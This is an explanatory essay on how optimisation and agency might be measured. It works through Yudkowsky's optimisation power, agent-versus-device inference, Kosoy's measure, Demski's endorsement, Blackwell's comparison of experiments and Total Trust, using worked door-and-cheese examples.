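However, the message "this machine always gives outcome 417" also takes 10 bits to name the outcome and makes every later report unnecessary. If it takes only 5 more bits to say that something always happens, this message is 85 bits ahead of chance after ten runs, while the optimiser message is 70 bits ahead. The 15-bit difference remains however many times we run the machine. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always lands heads, where we gain nothing by adding that the coin wants to land that way.

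An explanation that uses a goal therefore has to explain the behaviour better than the best one without a goal. Yudkowsky thinks this happens when we can disturb a system enough to make its intermediate steps unpredictable, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Suppose roadworks close a different road every morning and Ruth still catches her train. A rule for which turns she takes would need an entry for every closure, whereas the goal of catching the train covers all of them.

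"Ruth always ends up on the train" predicts the end of her journey just as well, but it doesn't predict that she will turn round at a closed bridge, or what she will do if the train is cancelled. If we suppose that she prefers arriving early to arriving late, we can guess that she will take the next train. Making the usual outcome impossible is therefore a better test than watching it happen again.

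The result also depends on who is describing the behaviour. Yudkowsky says that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to treat people as having goals, because it could model the regularities of their brains like the moving parts of a machine. On his account, the rest of us need the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

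### Scores and likelihoods

Yudkowsky also claims that optimisation power can be used directly in Bayesian updating. A commenter on his post objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Like a p-value, optimisation power includes the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen, in this case better ones. A correct update uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual outcome if there is an optimiser divided by its probability if there isn't.

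In the commenter's example, we know that any optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome worth 10. This outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024, because an optimiser would have done far better.

The commenter allowed that the reasoning might work if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose it is equally likely to score in each one-bit interval from 0 to 100. Then it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring between 10 and 11 bits. Without an optimiser, the chance of that score is 1 in 2,048. The outcome therefore multiplies the odds of an optimiser against chance by about 20, not 1,024. If the prior probability of an optimiser was one in a million, it is still very unlikely. Each further bit doubles the ratio, so under this assumption the strength of the evidence, measured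 in bits, is the score minus a constant.

The objection seems right about optimisation power, but it doesn't affect the message-length argument. A message that first specifies an optimiser of at least 100 bits has no codeword for a 10-bit outcome, so an observer who compares whole messages would reject that optimiser immediately.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison of descriptions into a calculation for a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. The device description is a rule that gives the probability of each output given what has happened so far. The agent description says that the system has a utility function and usually chooses the action that would yield the most utility in its environment.

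Under the new definition, a falling stone is a device, because supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, whereas a mechanical description of the network would mostly be a huge list of numbers. Hubinger and colleagues would not call this network an optimiser, because it can play well without searching through future moves.

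To make the calculation, they take many possible devices, give each a prior weight, and average the probabilities that these devices give to the observed outputs. Call the result *D*. The same calculation for many possible agents gives *A*. If a device and an agent are equally probable to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*).

A goal's prior weight has the same effect as a penalty for the number of bits needed to name it. If there are four equally weighted goals, for instance, each has a prior weight of 1/4, which is a penalty of 2 bits.

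Orseau and colleagues tried this on a yellow triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 2⁴⁸ deterministic devices. In a new situation, the average over devices gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move all ten times it has been in that situation, that move's probability rises to 11/14.

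An agent knows the whole map and wants to reach one of four balloons. The program works out the best moves towards each balloon from every cell, and allows for mistakes by averaging over all possible error rates. If the agent has made a best move at each of the first ten steps, the probability that its next move will also be a best move is 11/12.

The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. The table gives −log₂ *D* and −log₂ *A*, converted from the natural logarithms in the paper. These are the lengths, in bits, of the best messages describing the triangle's moves, so the shorter message is preferred.

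| Path | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Along the walls, turning when one is in front | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device (92%) |

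The verdicts are mostly as expected, but they don't measure how well the triangle optimises. The direct path to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent, while the clumsy path to the blue balloon gives about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

The verdicts also depend heavily on which agents are on the list. For the path that changes direction, the researchers allowed agents to switch goals, with a probability that falls over time. Without this, the agent description takes 132.9 bits, and the device description is 40 bits shorter instead of 49 bits longer. The researchers acknowledge that one might say the triangle following the walls "wants to avoid walls", but think the simple turning rule makes this unnecessary. They may be right, but their test couldn't have shown otherwise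 because the only goals on the list were balloons.

The formula gives a 92% probability that the random path came from a device, because it assumes that everything is a device or an agent. Yet recording 100 random choices among four moves takes exactly 200 bits, so both descriptions are worse than saying that the moves are random. It would be safer to report a verdict only when the winning description is also better than the random one.

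### The price of computation

The grid has a short list of devices and an even shorter list of goals. Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every device a computer program could describe. An obvious way to weight the programs is a Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

But one of these programs is an interpreter, which takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. The interpreter and an agent's goal together form a device that behaves as the agent does. The device description is therefore longer than the agent description by at most the length of the interpreter, however much behaviour we observe. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a limit so high that it hardly matters. But in a programming language with planning built in, the interpreter might take only a few bits,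 and then nothing would look much more like an agent than like a device.

We can avoid this with a speed prior, which penalises running time as well as length. Planning takes a lot of computation, so a device that plans gets a large penalty. However, the agent descriptions still aren't penalised for their planning. Since any device can be rewritten as an agent with a sufficiently contrived goal, everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising goals more heavily, for example by counting each bit in a goal's description twice. They don't derive the number two from anything, so borderline verdicts would depend on an arbitrary choice.

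Later work still compares a system's behaviour with what we would expect if it had a particular goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats a system as if it were trying to maximise the probability of some goal event. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that works with either a known utility function or a set of candidates.

### Kosoy's measure

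Vanessa Kosoy's measure is closer to optimisation power. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define the intelligence of an agent as

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[Lₚₒₗ(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ Lₚₒₗ(⌜G⌝, G∗, ζ)], for a policy π drawn at random from ξ.

This looks forbidding, but each term has a simple job:

- G is the agent's program, and G∗ is the policy that the program carries out.
- ξ is the baseline, which gives each policy a probability of being drawn.
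- ζ contains the beliefs used to judge policies, in the form of a prior over hypotheses about the physical world and about what programs output.
- L is a loss function, which is a utility function turned upside down, so lower numbers are better.
- ⌜G⌝ identifies the agent's place in the world, so that we can consider what would happen if a different policy were running there.
- Lₚₒₗ is the expected loss from following a policy. A hypothesis here may allow a range of probabilities instead of fixing them exactly, and the calculation uses the worst case.

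The score g is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's. If one policy in 1,024 does, g is 10 bits. Doing at least as well means having a loss ≤ the agent's or, if we use utilities instead, a utility ≥ the agent's. If we kept ≤ for utilities, the best agents would score close to zero.

Yudkowsky had suggested something similar for plans, but with no obvious way to count them. Kosoy and Appel propose a simplicity prior, which gives simple policies more weight than complicated ones. If each extra bit in a policy's shortest program halves its weight, then g is roughly the length of the shortest program that does as well as the agent. Adding a thousand complicated, foolish policies therefore barely changes g.

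This baseline also gives the coin that always lands heads a low score, only a few bits, even if we suppose that its goal is to land heads. A program that always outputs "heads" is very short, so a random draw has a good chance of producing it. The baseline already includes the rival mechanical descriptions that Yudkowsky had to compare with the goal separately.

Kosoy later added a rule for inferring the utility function, as part of a proposal called PreDCA. Under this proposal, an AI system would work out which people created it, infer their goals from what they did before it existed, and pursue those goals. The rule is

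P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) ÷ Pr[U(⌜G⌝, π) ≥ U(⌜G⌝, G∗)],

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function, meaning the length of the shortest program that computes it. Taking logarithms to base two gives

log₂ P(U) = g − K(U) + a constant.

A utility function is therefore probable if it is simple to state and the agent is unusually good at satisfying it. The difference g − K(U) also measures how agent-like the program is. It is another form of Yudkowsky's profit, since g is what we gain by supposing that the agent has the goal and K(U) is the complexity that the goal adds.

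Consider a program that plays chess well, with some invented figures. Assume that the baseline charges policies for running time as well as length.

| Supposed goal | Bits to state it | g | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 2,000 | 50,000 | 48,000 |
| Make legal moves | 1,950 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Make exactly the moves this program makes | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |

As with the bottle cap, the program achieves this last goal perfectly, but stating the goal requires stating the whole policy, and the length of that description cancels everything gained from the perfect fit. Winning is a far better hypothesis because defining winning is much easier than playing well.

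This depends on the baseline. Suppose instead that we give every policy the same probability, and that the program has to choose among 30 moves in each of a million positions. Matching its policy exactly scores 4.9 million bits, and stating that policy still takes only 80,000. "Win at chess" takes 78,000 fewer bits to state. But if two moves are equally good in 100,000 of the positions, at least 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ policies win as often, so this goal scores at least 100,000 bits less. Under the rule, we would conclude that the program's goal is to make exactly the moves it makes.

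Penalising running time also matters, because a short program can consider every possible continuation and choose the best, though running it would take an absurdly long time. That program might need only 100 bits beyond the rules of chess and the definition of winning. If only length counted, it would limit g to about 2,100 bits for any chess player, and winning would be worth about 100 bits after subtracting the bits needed to specify the goal. *The learning-theoretic agenda* mentions a similar problem with ADAM, a later measure, but doesn't claim to prove it. Some very agentic programs may score low under ADAM because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple.

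Kosoy has also proposed versions that penalise the use of time and memory. Checking whether someone has won a chess game takes much less time than finding good moves, so these versions can account for the difficulty of playing well. The same system may therefore count as an agent when the penalty for computation is high and as something simpler when it is low, much as Yudkowsky said of people and powerful minds.

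### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every utility function, and a simplicity prior over all programs is uncomputable for the same reason. We can show that a goal is simple by writing a short program for it, and that an agent is less impressive than it seemed by finding a simple policy that does equally well. But failing to find such a policy doesn't prove that none exists. A real system could at best estimate g − K(U) and revise its estimate as it found shorter programs.

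Kosoy and Appel point out that g is undefined for agents that no program can implement, and that no agent can have infinite g. They expect it to be possible to prove that there are agents with arbitrarily high finite g, at least once they have extended the theory to an unlimited time horizon.

The formula also requires the agent's program, but an observer often sees only behaviour, which many different programs could have produced. Kosoy's solution in PreDCA is to choose the program with the highest g − K(U). That makes sense if we already know that a person is there and want to know their goal. It seems biased as a test of whether anything is optimising, because it always picks the interpretation most favourable to there being an agent.

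A stranger problem comes from treating the agent as part of the universe, with no sharp boundary around it. In this framework, the loss can't increase when the universe runs more computations, other things being equal, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome. People can easily imagine worse. When a reader asked how the theory could then represent human goals, Kosoy replied that she didn't know, but listed some possibilities. She calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. It is serious for PreDCA because the rule can't infer the real utility function of anyone who would rather have no world than a terrible one.

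Both approaches also need someone to specify the agent's beliefs. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment, but in their experiments every agent knows the map. Suppose the triangle wrongly thinks there is a gap in a wall and heads for it on the way to the blue balloon. The program will count those moves as errors, and may classify the triangle as an agent that wants a different balloon or as only a device.

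## How can optimisation be compared across agents with different beliefs?

Ann and Ben are looking for cheese that is behind one of two doors, and each may open only one. Ann thinks the cheese has a 90% chance of being on the left, so she opens the left door. Ben thinks that chance is 20%, so he opens the right door. Clare, who is watching them, thinks the chance that it is on the left is 60%.

The baseline here is a random choice of door, which has an even chance of finding the cheese wherever it is, so finding the cheese scores one bit and missing it scores zero. An action's optimisation power is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Ann, Ben and Clare can agree on the baseline and the scores, but they disagree about the probabilities.

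| Whose beliefs we use | Ann's choice (left) | Ben's choice (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's | 0.9 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Ben's | 0.2 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Clare's | 0.6 bits | 0.4 bits |

A random choice has an expected score of 0.5 bits on anyone's beliefs, so by Clare's beliefs Ben does worse than chance. But he has reasoned correctly, since opening the right door is the best way to get the cheese if his beliefs are true. Ann has done equally well by her own beliefs. Both maximise expected utility perfectly, and which of them is the stronger optimiser depends on whose beliefs are used to score them.

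Even with a different formula, the result depends on whose beliefs we use. If we measure the gain in expected utility over the baseline and count the cheese as worth 1, Ann gains 0.4 by her own beliefs, loses 0.3 by Ben's and gains 0.1 by Clare's. Opening both doors would show who found the cheese, but one success may be luck.

### Maximising and succeeding

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, and three collaborators have looked for a connection between maximising expected utility and getting what one wants. They were struck by how little the standard theory predicts. A rock, like the bottle cap, can be described as a perfect maximiser if we assign it a utility function that ranks staying where it is, or rolling when bumped, above everything else.

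They suggest that the rock passes because its utility has no obvious scale, such as money. If we know that someone values money, we can at least say that they won't, if they are a maximiser, pay for trades that return them to where they started. But this doesn't rule out Ben, who may avoid such trades and still open the wrong door.

The group therefore turned to Flint's account, in which an optimising system moves towards a small set of target states from many starting points and recovers from disturbances. They asked whether expected utility maximisers would reach their targets from more starting points than other agents, or by shorter routes, as a good robot hand might solve a Rubik's cube in fewer turns. To put both theories in the same terms, they gave probabilities and utilities to whole histories of the system. The desirability of a set of histories *H* is then an average over the different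 ways *H* could come about:

Des(*H*) = Σ P(*Hᵢ* | *H*) × Des(*Hᵢ*), where the sets *Hᵢ* divide up *H*.

The simplest way to add an agent is to let it choose, at certain moments, which of several sets of histories will contain the actual one. A maximiser chooses the most desirable set. Alternatively, the agent might choose the laws by which the system moves. It might also be part of the system, in which case a better maximiser means a different range of starting states. The group hoped to prove that giving a maximiser more actions makes the system a more robust optimiser, but had only set out the framework and some possible routes to a proof.

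A theorem that more options make a maximiser more successful would have to assume that its beliefs are good enough by the standards of whoever is measuring the success. Suppose Ben already owns one piece of cheese and can now bet it on the right door, winning another piece if he is correct. By his own beliefs, the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 pieces, so he takes the bet. By Clare's beliefs, the expected result is a loss of 0.2 pieces. An extra option can't lower Ben's expected utility by his own beliefs, because he could ignore it, but it can lower his expected utility by someone else's.

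Demski's group accept that measuring optimisation requires an observer. They regard probabilities as subjective, and treat the possible states, the histories and the target as parts of the observer's model. If a "small" target means an improbable one, Baker's worry that knowledge eliminates optimisation also applies to Flint's account, because an observer who expects the agent to reach the target won't consider the target improbable.

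One commenter suggested using entropy, since an observer learns little from seeing the final state a powerful optimiser produces. The group replied that this raises the same difficulty. For continuous states, the usual extension of entropy depends on the coordinates used to describe them, and the version that avoids this requires someone to choose a standard of comparison.

### Vingean agency

In separate work, Demski considers agents whose actions an observer can't predict. Suppose Clare thinks Dan knows everything she knows, and possibly more. She doesn't know which door he will open, but she expects his choice to be at least as good as the best plan she could think of. Demski calls this Vingean agency, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict someone smarter than yourself.

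Clare hardly needs to track Dan's beliefs separately from her own, because she doesn't think he is mistaken about anything. Suppose she knows that he has looked behind the doors. She still thinks there is a 60% chance that the cheese is on the left, so she thinks there is a 60% chance that Dan is certain it is on the left and a 40% chance that he is certain it isn't. On average, then, she expects his confidence in "left" to be 60%, the same as her own. When he walks towards the left door, she can conclude that the cheese is there.

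Under Clare's beliefs, Dan's expected score is 1 bit and Ann's is 0.6 bits, even though Clare knows which door Ann will open but not which one Dan will open. A judge can therefore give someone a high score without being able to predict what they will do.

Dan's Vingean agency disappears if Clare comes to understand more than he does and can predict all his movements. Demski describes a spectrum from agents who know strictly more than the observer to agents whose behaviour the observer can predict completely, with most agents somewhere between. He suggests that Yudkowsky's measure belongs near the unpredictable end and Flint's near the predictable end, since Flint studies systems whose whole dynamics we know. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also belongs near the predictable end, because it starts from all of an agent's preferences, including those about choices it will never face. Demski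 thinks this may be why expected utility theory has become disconnected from the part of agency that involves success.

One commenter didn't see why it should be a problem if optimisation vanishes for a fully informed observer. We can predict that a helium balloon will rise by comparing the densities of gases, and this remains a good explanation even if someone could calculate the path of every molecule. Demski agreed that abstractions work like this, but said the problem was like trying to understand entropy without mentioning uncertainty. Someone who described the balloon only atom by atom would notice that its size depends on temperature but have no way to connect the two. If he is right, a theory of optimisation has to account for the observer's uncertainty, and one that assumes a fully informed observer will leave it out.

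Kosoy objected to the idea that a Vingean agent's beliefs are of no use to an observer. Her framework, in which agency depends on the amount of computation required, includes an agent's prior beliefs as well as its utility function. Another agent's beliefs may predictably differ from ours because we have seen evidence the agent has not seen.

Suppose Clare saw someone move the cheese from left to right while Dan was out of the room. However clever Dan is, she should expect him to try the left door. Kosoy adds that Clare should allow that he might work out the truth from a clue she missed, but shouldn't be confident that he will. Even an arbitrarily intelligent AI would have trouble inferring some facts about our world without any information from outside. Demski's extreme case rules out this kind of ignorance by stipulating that the agent knows everything the observer knows. But agents like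 that must be rare, so Kosoy's reply probably applies to most real comparisons.

Another commenter asked about a mediocre physicist observing a colleague who has just invented general relativity. He knows she believes that time and space are relative, but he can't use this to calculate anything, so he should keep using Newton's physics for his own predictions. Demski answered that the physicist can accept her claim as true without understanding it, and so still needs only one set of beliefs. Demski was less sure about a case where she covered a whiteboard with mathematics that the physicist couldn't divide into equations. To predict what she would write next, the physicist would seem to need a special model of her.

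Vingean agency also depends on the observer, which can seem wrong. A critic pointed out that children are agents even to adults who are better at everything. Demski replied that children often surprise us in pursuit of their goals, and that we can also adopt the viewpoint of an observer with less time, memory or data. Someone else noted that an adult who had to move a child's arm by choosing the angle of every joint would do worse than the child. These replies let us treat a child as an agent, but they do so by changing the observer.

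### Endorsement

Demski's definition of what it takes to see something as an optimiser is based on a relation he calls endorsement. In the simplest case, Clare endorses Dan's belief about *X* if she would adopt it on learning what it is:

P₁(*X* | "P₂(*X*) = *p*") = *p*,

where P₁ is Clare's probability distribution and P₂ is Dan's. The quotation marks show that Dan's belief appears here as an event in Clare's model of the world, which she has to interpret as a belief about *X*.

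Suppose Clare and Dan both think a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and then only Dan sees the result. If Clare learns that he is now nearly certain of heads, she becomes nearly certain too. But if Dan learns that Clare still thinks heads is 50% likely, he doesn't go back to 50%. Endorsement is therefore asymmetric. Demski considers this essential, because if we could endorse only opinions identical to our own, we could never learn from anyone.

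Clare doesn't endorse Ann's belief about the cheese. She knows that Ann is 90% confident in the left door and is still only 60% confident herself. To compare their choices as well as their beliefs, Demski uses a more general definition. Let *A* be the set of available actions, and let C₁ and C₂ be the procedures that Clare and the other agent use to choose from it. Often such a procedure just picks the action with the highest expected utility, but Demski also allows for cruder methods. Clare endorses the other agent as optimising for a utility function U if

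C₁(*A*; U, P₁ given "C₂(*A*; U, P₂) = *a*") = *a*.

This means that if Clare had the goal U and learned that the other agent had chosen *a*, she would choose *a* too. She need not actually share the goal. For example, she might endorse a burglar's choice of window as a way of getting into a house while hoping that he fails. Demski uses the term "absolute endorsement" for the special case in which U is the observer's own utility function.

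The definition uses choices because different beliefs can have the same average. Suppose there are three doors, numbered 1 to 3, and someone's average estimate of the best one is 2. They may be sure it is door 2, or they may have no idea which it is.

Demski distinguishes two versions of this relation. In selection endorsement, U depends only on the action, as when someone looks for the shortest route on a printed map. In control endorsement, U also depends on the state of the world, as when someone chooses a route without knowing the traffic. He thinks control endorsement captures what it means to regard something as an agent.

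We can describe Ann and Ben as selectors or as controllers. As selectors, they each pick the door with the higher number. Ann's numbers are 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8. This description hides their beliefs inside their utility functions, so they seem to have different goals, which both achieve perfectly. As controllers, they share the goal of finding the cheese but have different beliefs about where it is. Only this second description lets us ask which of them is better at pursuing the goal.

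Clare control-endorses Ann as a cheese-seeker, since Clare would also open the left door. She doesn't control-endorse Ben. Control-endorsement therefore puts Ann above Ben, as the expected scores do, but it doesn't need a baseline of random choices. Demski regards this as an advantage over Yudkowsky's measure, because Clare can use her real beliefs, while Yudkowsky's measure requires the observer to imagine the world without the agent.

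However, the definition is easy to satisfy when Clare already knows what the other party will do. Suppose a sign has rusted so that it always points left. If Clare treats the sign's direction as a choice of door, she would make the same choice, so she endorses the sign as much as Ann. To exclude the sign, we could also require that knowing the choice sometimes changes what Clare does. Dan would pass this test, but both the sign and Ann would fail it.

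Endorsement is also all-or-nothing. To allow for degrees, Demski supposes that Clare hears the choices of two advisers, Bob and Carol. She trusts Carol more if she would follow Carol's choice even after learning Bob's, but would not follow Bob's after learning Carol's. This gives a partial ordering of advisers, which Demski expected to be transitive, though he hadn't checked.

A commenter showed that the relation isn't transitive. In a version of the counterexample that uses the doors, Clare has three advisers and initially thinks both doors are equally likely to be correct. Yan picks the correct door 75% of the time, and Zoe 99% of the time, independently of Yan. Xavier knows nothing about the cheese, but raises his hand whenever Zoe is wrong. Clare follows Yan whatever Xavier does, because Xavier's hand alone tells her nothing about the doors. She follows Zoe whatever Yan says, because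 when they disagree Zoe is 33 times as likely to be right. Transitivity would require Clare to follow Zoe whatever Xavier does, but when he raises his hand, Zoe is wrong and Clare should open the door Zoe didn't pick.

Demski wondered whether a different measure would be transitive. The commenter suspected that such an example will exist whenever advisers can carry information about each other, and that assuming they can't would be too restrictive.

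### Comparing sources of information

A much older theory avoids this problem by comparing sources one at a time. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell asked when one experiment is more informative than another. An experiment here is anything that gives signals whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, so Zoe's and Yan's advice both count. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, one experiment is at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with it, whatever their goals.

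Checking every possible goal would take forever, but Blackwell's theorem provides an equivalent test. Zoe's advice is at least as informative as Yan's if someone who hears only Zoe can imitate Yan by adding noise:

P(Yan's advice is *y* | state) = Σ *g*(*y* | *z*) × P(Zoe's advice is *z* | state), summed over *z*,

where the probabilities *g* must not depend on where the cheese is. In this case, reversing Zoe's advice at random 12 times in 49 is enough. The altered advice is right with probability 0.99 × 37/49 + 0.01 × 12/49, which is exactly 75%.

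Zoe's advice is at least as useful as Yan's for every goal, because anyone who has it can add the noise and achieve whatever they could have achieved with Yan's. They may do better without the noise. The converse part of the theorem is harder to prove. It says that if one source is never worse than another for any goal, adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.

The result doesn't depend on anyone's initial beliefs about the cheese either. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* describes how to compare experiments by the expected loss in each state separately. Whichever side the cheese is on, someone who follows Zoe's advice is wrong 1% of the time and someone who follows Yan's is wrong 25% of the time. Any combination of expected losses that is possible with Yan's advice is also possible with Zoe's, so the judge's probabilities for the two states don't matter.

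Xavier comes last in this ordering because anyone can imitate him by raising a hand 1% of the time. The comparison never combines two people's advice, so his knowledge of Zoe doesn't count and the ordering is transitive.

But it leaves most pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose one smoke alarm always sounds when there is a fire, but also sounds on 20% of the occasions when there isn't. Another never sounds without a fire, but misses 20% of fires. Adding noise to either alarm's output can't reproduce the other's, because only the first alarm's silence proves that there is no fire, and only the second alarm's sound proves that there is one.

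Which alarm is better depends on the owner's goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance of fire, staying in a burning building is a loss of 50, and leaving needlessly is a loss of 1. Obeying the first alarm gives an expected loss of 0.18. With the second, the owner does best to leave whether or not it sounds, which gives an expected loss of 0.9. If we swap the two losses, the owner does best to ignore the first alarm, with an expected loss of 0.1, while obeying the second gives an expected loss of only 0.02.

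We can rank more experiments if we consider fewer goals. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) introduced weaker comparisons that cover only decisions with a limited number of options. With only two possible states, as with the alarms, these comparisons agree with the full one, and the two kinds of error determine the ranking. *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) considers a class of preferences that includes those of people who prefer higher actions in higher states, such as wearing more clothes the colder it is. It gives a test for when an experiment with only two possible signals is better than another experiment for everyone in that class.

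Valuing truth for its own sake produces the same ordering. Pruss (2025) compared experiments by the expected accuracy of the beliefs they produce, using scoring rules that reward honest reports of probability. He counted one experiment as better only if it scored better on every such rule, and found that this comparison essentially dates back to Blackwell's 1953 paper.

Blackwell's ordering can't rank Ann and Ben because we know only what they believe on one occasion. We would also have to know what they would have believed if the cheese had been elsewhere. If Ann is 90% confident in the left door wherever the cheese is, her opinion gives no information about its location, even if she happens to be right.

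Having good information doesn't make someone a good optimiser. If there are two doors, the choices of a person who always opens the wrong one are as informative as those of a person who always opens the right one, because anyone who knows the pattern can do the opposite. Blackwell's ordering therefore ranks them equally, even though the person who opens the right door scores one bit of optimisation each time and the other scores zero.

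### Letting someone else decide

We can tell these two apart by asking whether Clare would let them choose for her. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Deference Done Better*, proposing that deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision, to use that person's probabilities instead of one's own. Clare's utilities stay the same, so the test concerns only beliefs.

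They developed this idea because the usual account of deference, which philosophers call Reflection, has a problem. Reflection closely resembles Demski's endorsement of beliefs. Under Reflection, if Clare learns that an expert has a certain set of opinions, she should adopt all of them. But suppose the expert is only 80% sure that her own opinions are the ones to follow. If Clare supposes that they are, she must be certain of this, but adopting the expert's opinions would make her only 80% sure. So nobody can follow Reflection with an expert who might have such doubts.

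The usual repair is for Clare to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that the expert's own opinions were the ones to follow. Dorst and colleagues show that this principle is too permissive. Suppose Clare thinks both doors equally likely, and the expert gives the correct door a probability of only 20%, wherever the cheese is. If the expert learned that her opinions were the ones to follow, she could work out where the cheese was, and so could Clare. This satisfies the repaired principle. But if Clare lets the expert bet one piece of cheese at even odds, the expert will choose the wrong door and lose it every time, whereas Clare would break even on average by guessing.

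In the new account, Clare defers to an expert if, for every set of options,

E(*S*) ≥ E(*O*) for each option *O* in the set,

where *S* is the policy of taking whichever option looks best by the expert's probabilities. Clare calculates both expectations with her own beliefs, before she knows the expert's. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*.

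To see why deferring requires Total Trust, suppose the expert sometimes values a lottery ticket at £10 or more and otherwise at less than £9. If Clare learned that the expert valued it at £10 or more, Clare would value it at only £8. Clare can have either the ticket or £9 in cash, and she can let the expert choose for her. The expert would take the ticket only when she values it at £10 or more, and in those cases Clare would prefer the cash. Clare therefore does better to always take the £9 than to let the expert choose.

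Total Trust is weaker than Reflection in a useful way. A series post on *local trust*, which explains the theory for a wider audience, gives the example of a forecaster who always gives rain a probability of either 60% or 40%. You know that it always rains after she says 60% and never after she says 40%. You would much rather bet with her probabilities than with your own 50%, but you wouldn't adopt them, because on hearing 60% you would be certain of rain.

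Demski's condition that you endorse her beliefs fails here because it requires you to have nothing to add once you have heard her forecast. Total Trust requires only that you expect to do better with her forecast than without any. A commenter on Demski's proposal recommended Total Trust for this reason, and it seems closer to what we mean when we call someone more competent than ourselves.

It is still a demanding condition because it covers every decision, and an expert can be trusted on every yes-or-no question without meeting it. Suppose there are three doors, and Clare gives them probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The expert's probabilities are 45%, 10% and 45% if the cheese is behind the first door, 15%, 70% and 15% if it is behind the second, and 30%, 10% and 60% if it is behind the third. Dorst and colleagues checked by computer that Clare trusts this expert on every yes-or-no question,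 including conditional ones. But suppose a bet pays 29 if the cheese is behind the first door, loses 3 if it is behind the second and loses 13 if it is behind the third. The expert will accept the bet wherever the cheese is, expecting to gain at least 0.3, while Clare expects the bet to lose 0.26.

An expert can also be more accurate than Clare by a standard measure without deserving this kind of trust. Suppose Clare's probabilities that the cheese is behind the first, second and third doors are 40%, 10% and 50%. The expert's probabilities are the same as hers if the cheese is behind the third door, and 90%, 10% and 0% otherwise. Clare expects the expert to do better on every proposition by the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a probability and the truth. But suppose a ticket costs 85p and pays £1 if the cheese is behind the first door. The expert buys it whenever the cheese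 is behind either of the first two doors. By Clare's probabilities, this policy has a 40% chance of gaining 15p and a 10% chance of losing 85p, an average loss of 2.5p.

Total Trust corresponds to greater expected accuracy for every quantity, by every measure that rewards honest estimates. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result to measures that give one overall score for someone's estimates of everything. We therefore can't replace the long list of possible decisions with a single test of accuracy unless we already know which decisions matter.

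Dorst and colleagues also define trust on a single question, since we can trust a weather forecaster about the weather without trusting them about unrelated subjects. In the example in *local trust*, you think there is a 40% chance of rain, and Alice will say 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. If you learn only that she said at least 75%, your own estimate becomes 75%. If you learn that she said exactly 75%, it becomes 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still let her place any bet on rain for you if the alternative was to bet without hearing her forecast. You would do better still to hear the forecast, correct it and place the bet yourself.

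*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a similar conclusion about advice from AI systems. It argues that people should treat AI outputs as part of their total evidence, not as a replacement for their own reasons. It also argues that uncritical deference is a greater danger with AI systems because they are opaque and give few signs when they fail.

These conditions distinguish Ann from Ben in more detail than their scores do. If Clare has to open a door, she is happy to let Ann's beliefs decide which one, but not Ben's. However, she wouldn't let Ann's beliefs decide whether to take a bet that costs 0.8 pieces of cheese and pays one piece if the cheese is on the left, because Ann would accept it and Clare expects it to lose her 0.2 pieces.

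### Where the judge comes back in

Zoe's advice is better than Yan's for every goal and every initial belief about the doors, provided people agree on how often each of them is right in each state. Total Trust also covers every goal, but only from one person's point of view, since another judge might expect the same expert to do badly. For the goal of finding the cheese, Ann is a stronger optimiser than Ben according to any judge who thinks the cheese is more likely to be on the left than on the right, while anyone who thinks the opposite will rank Ben higher.

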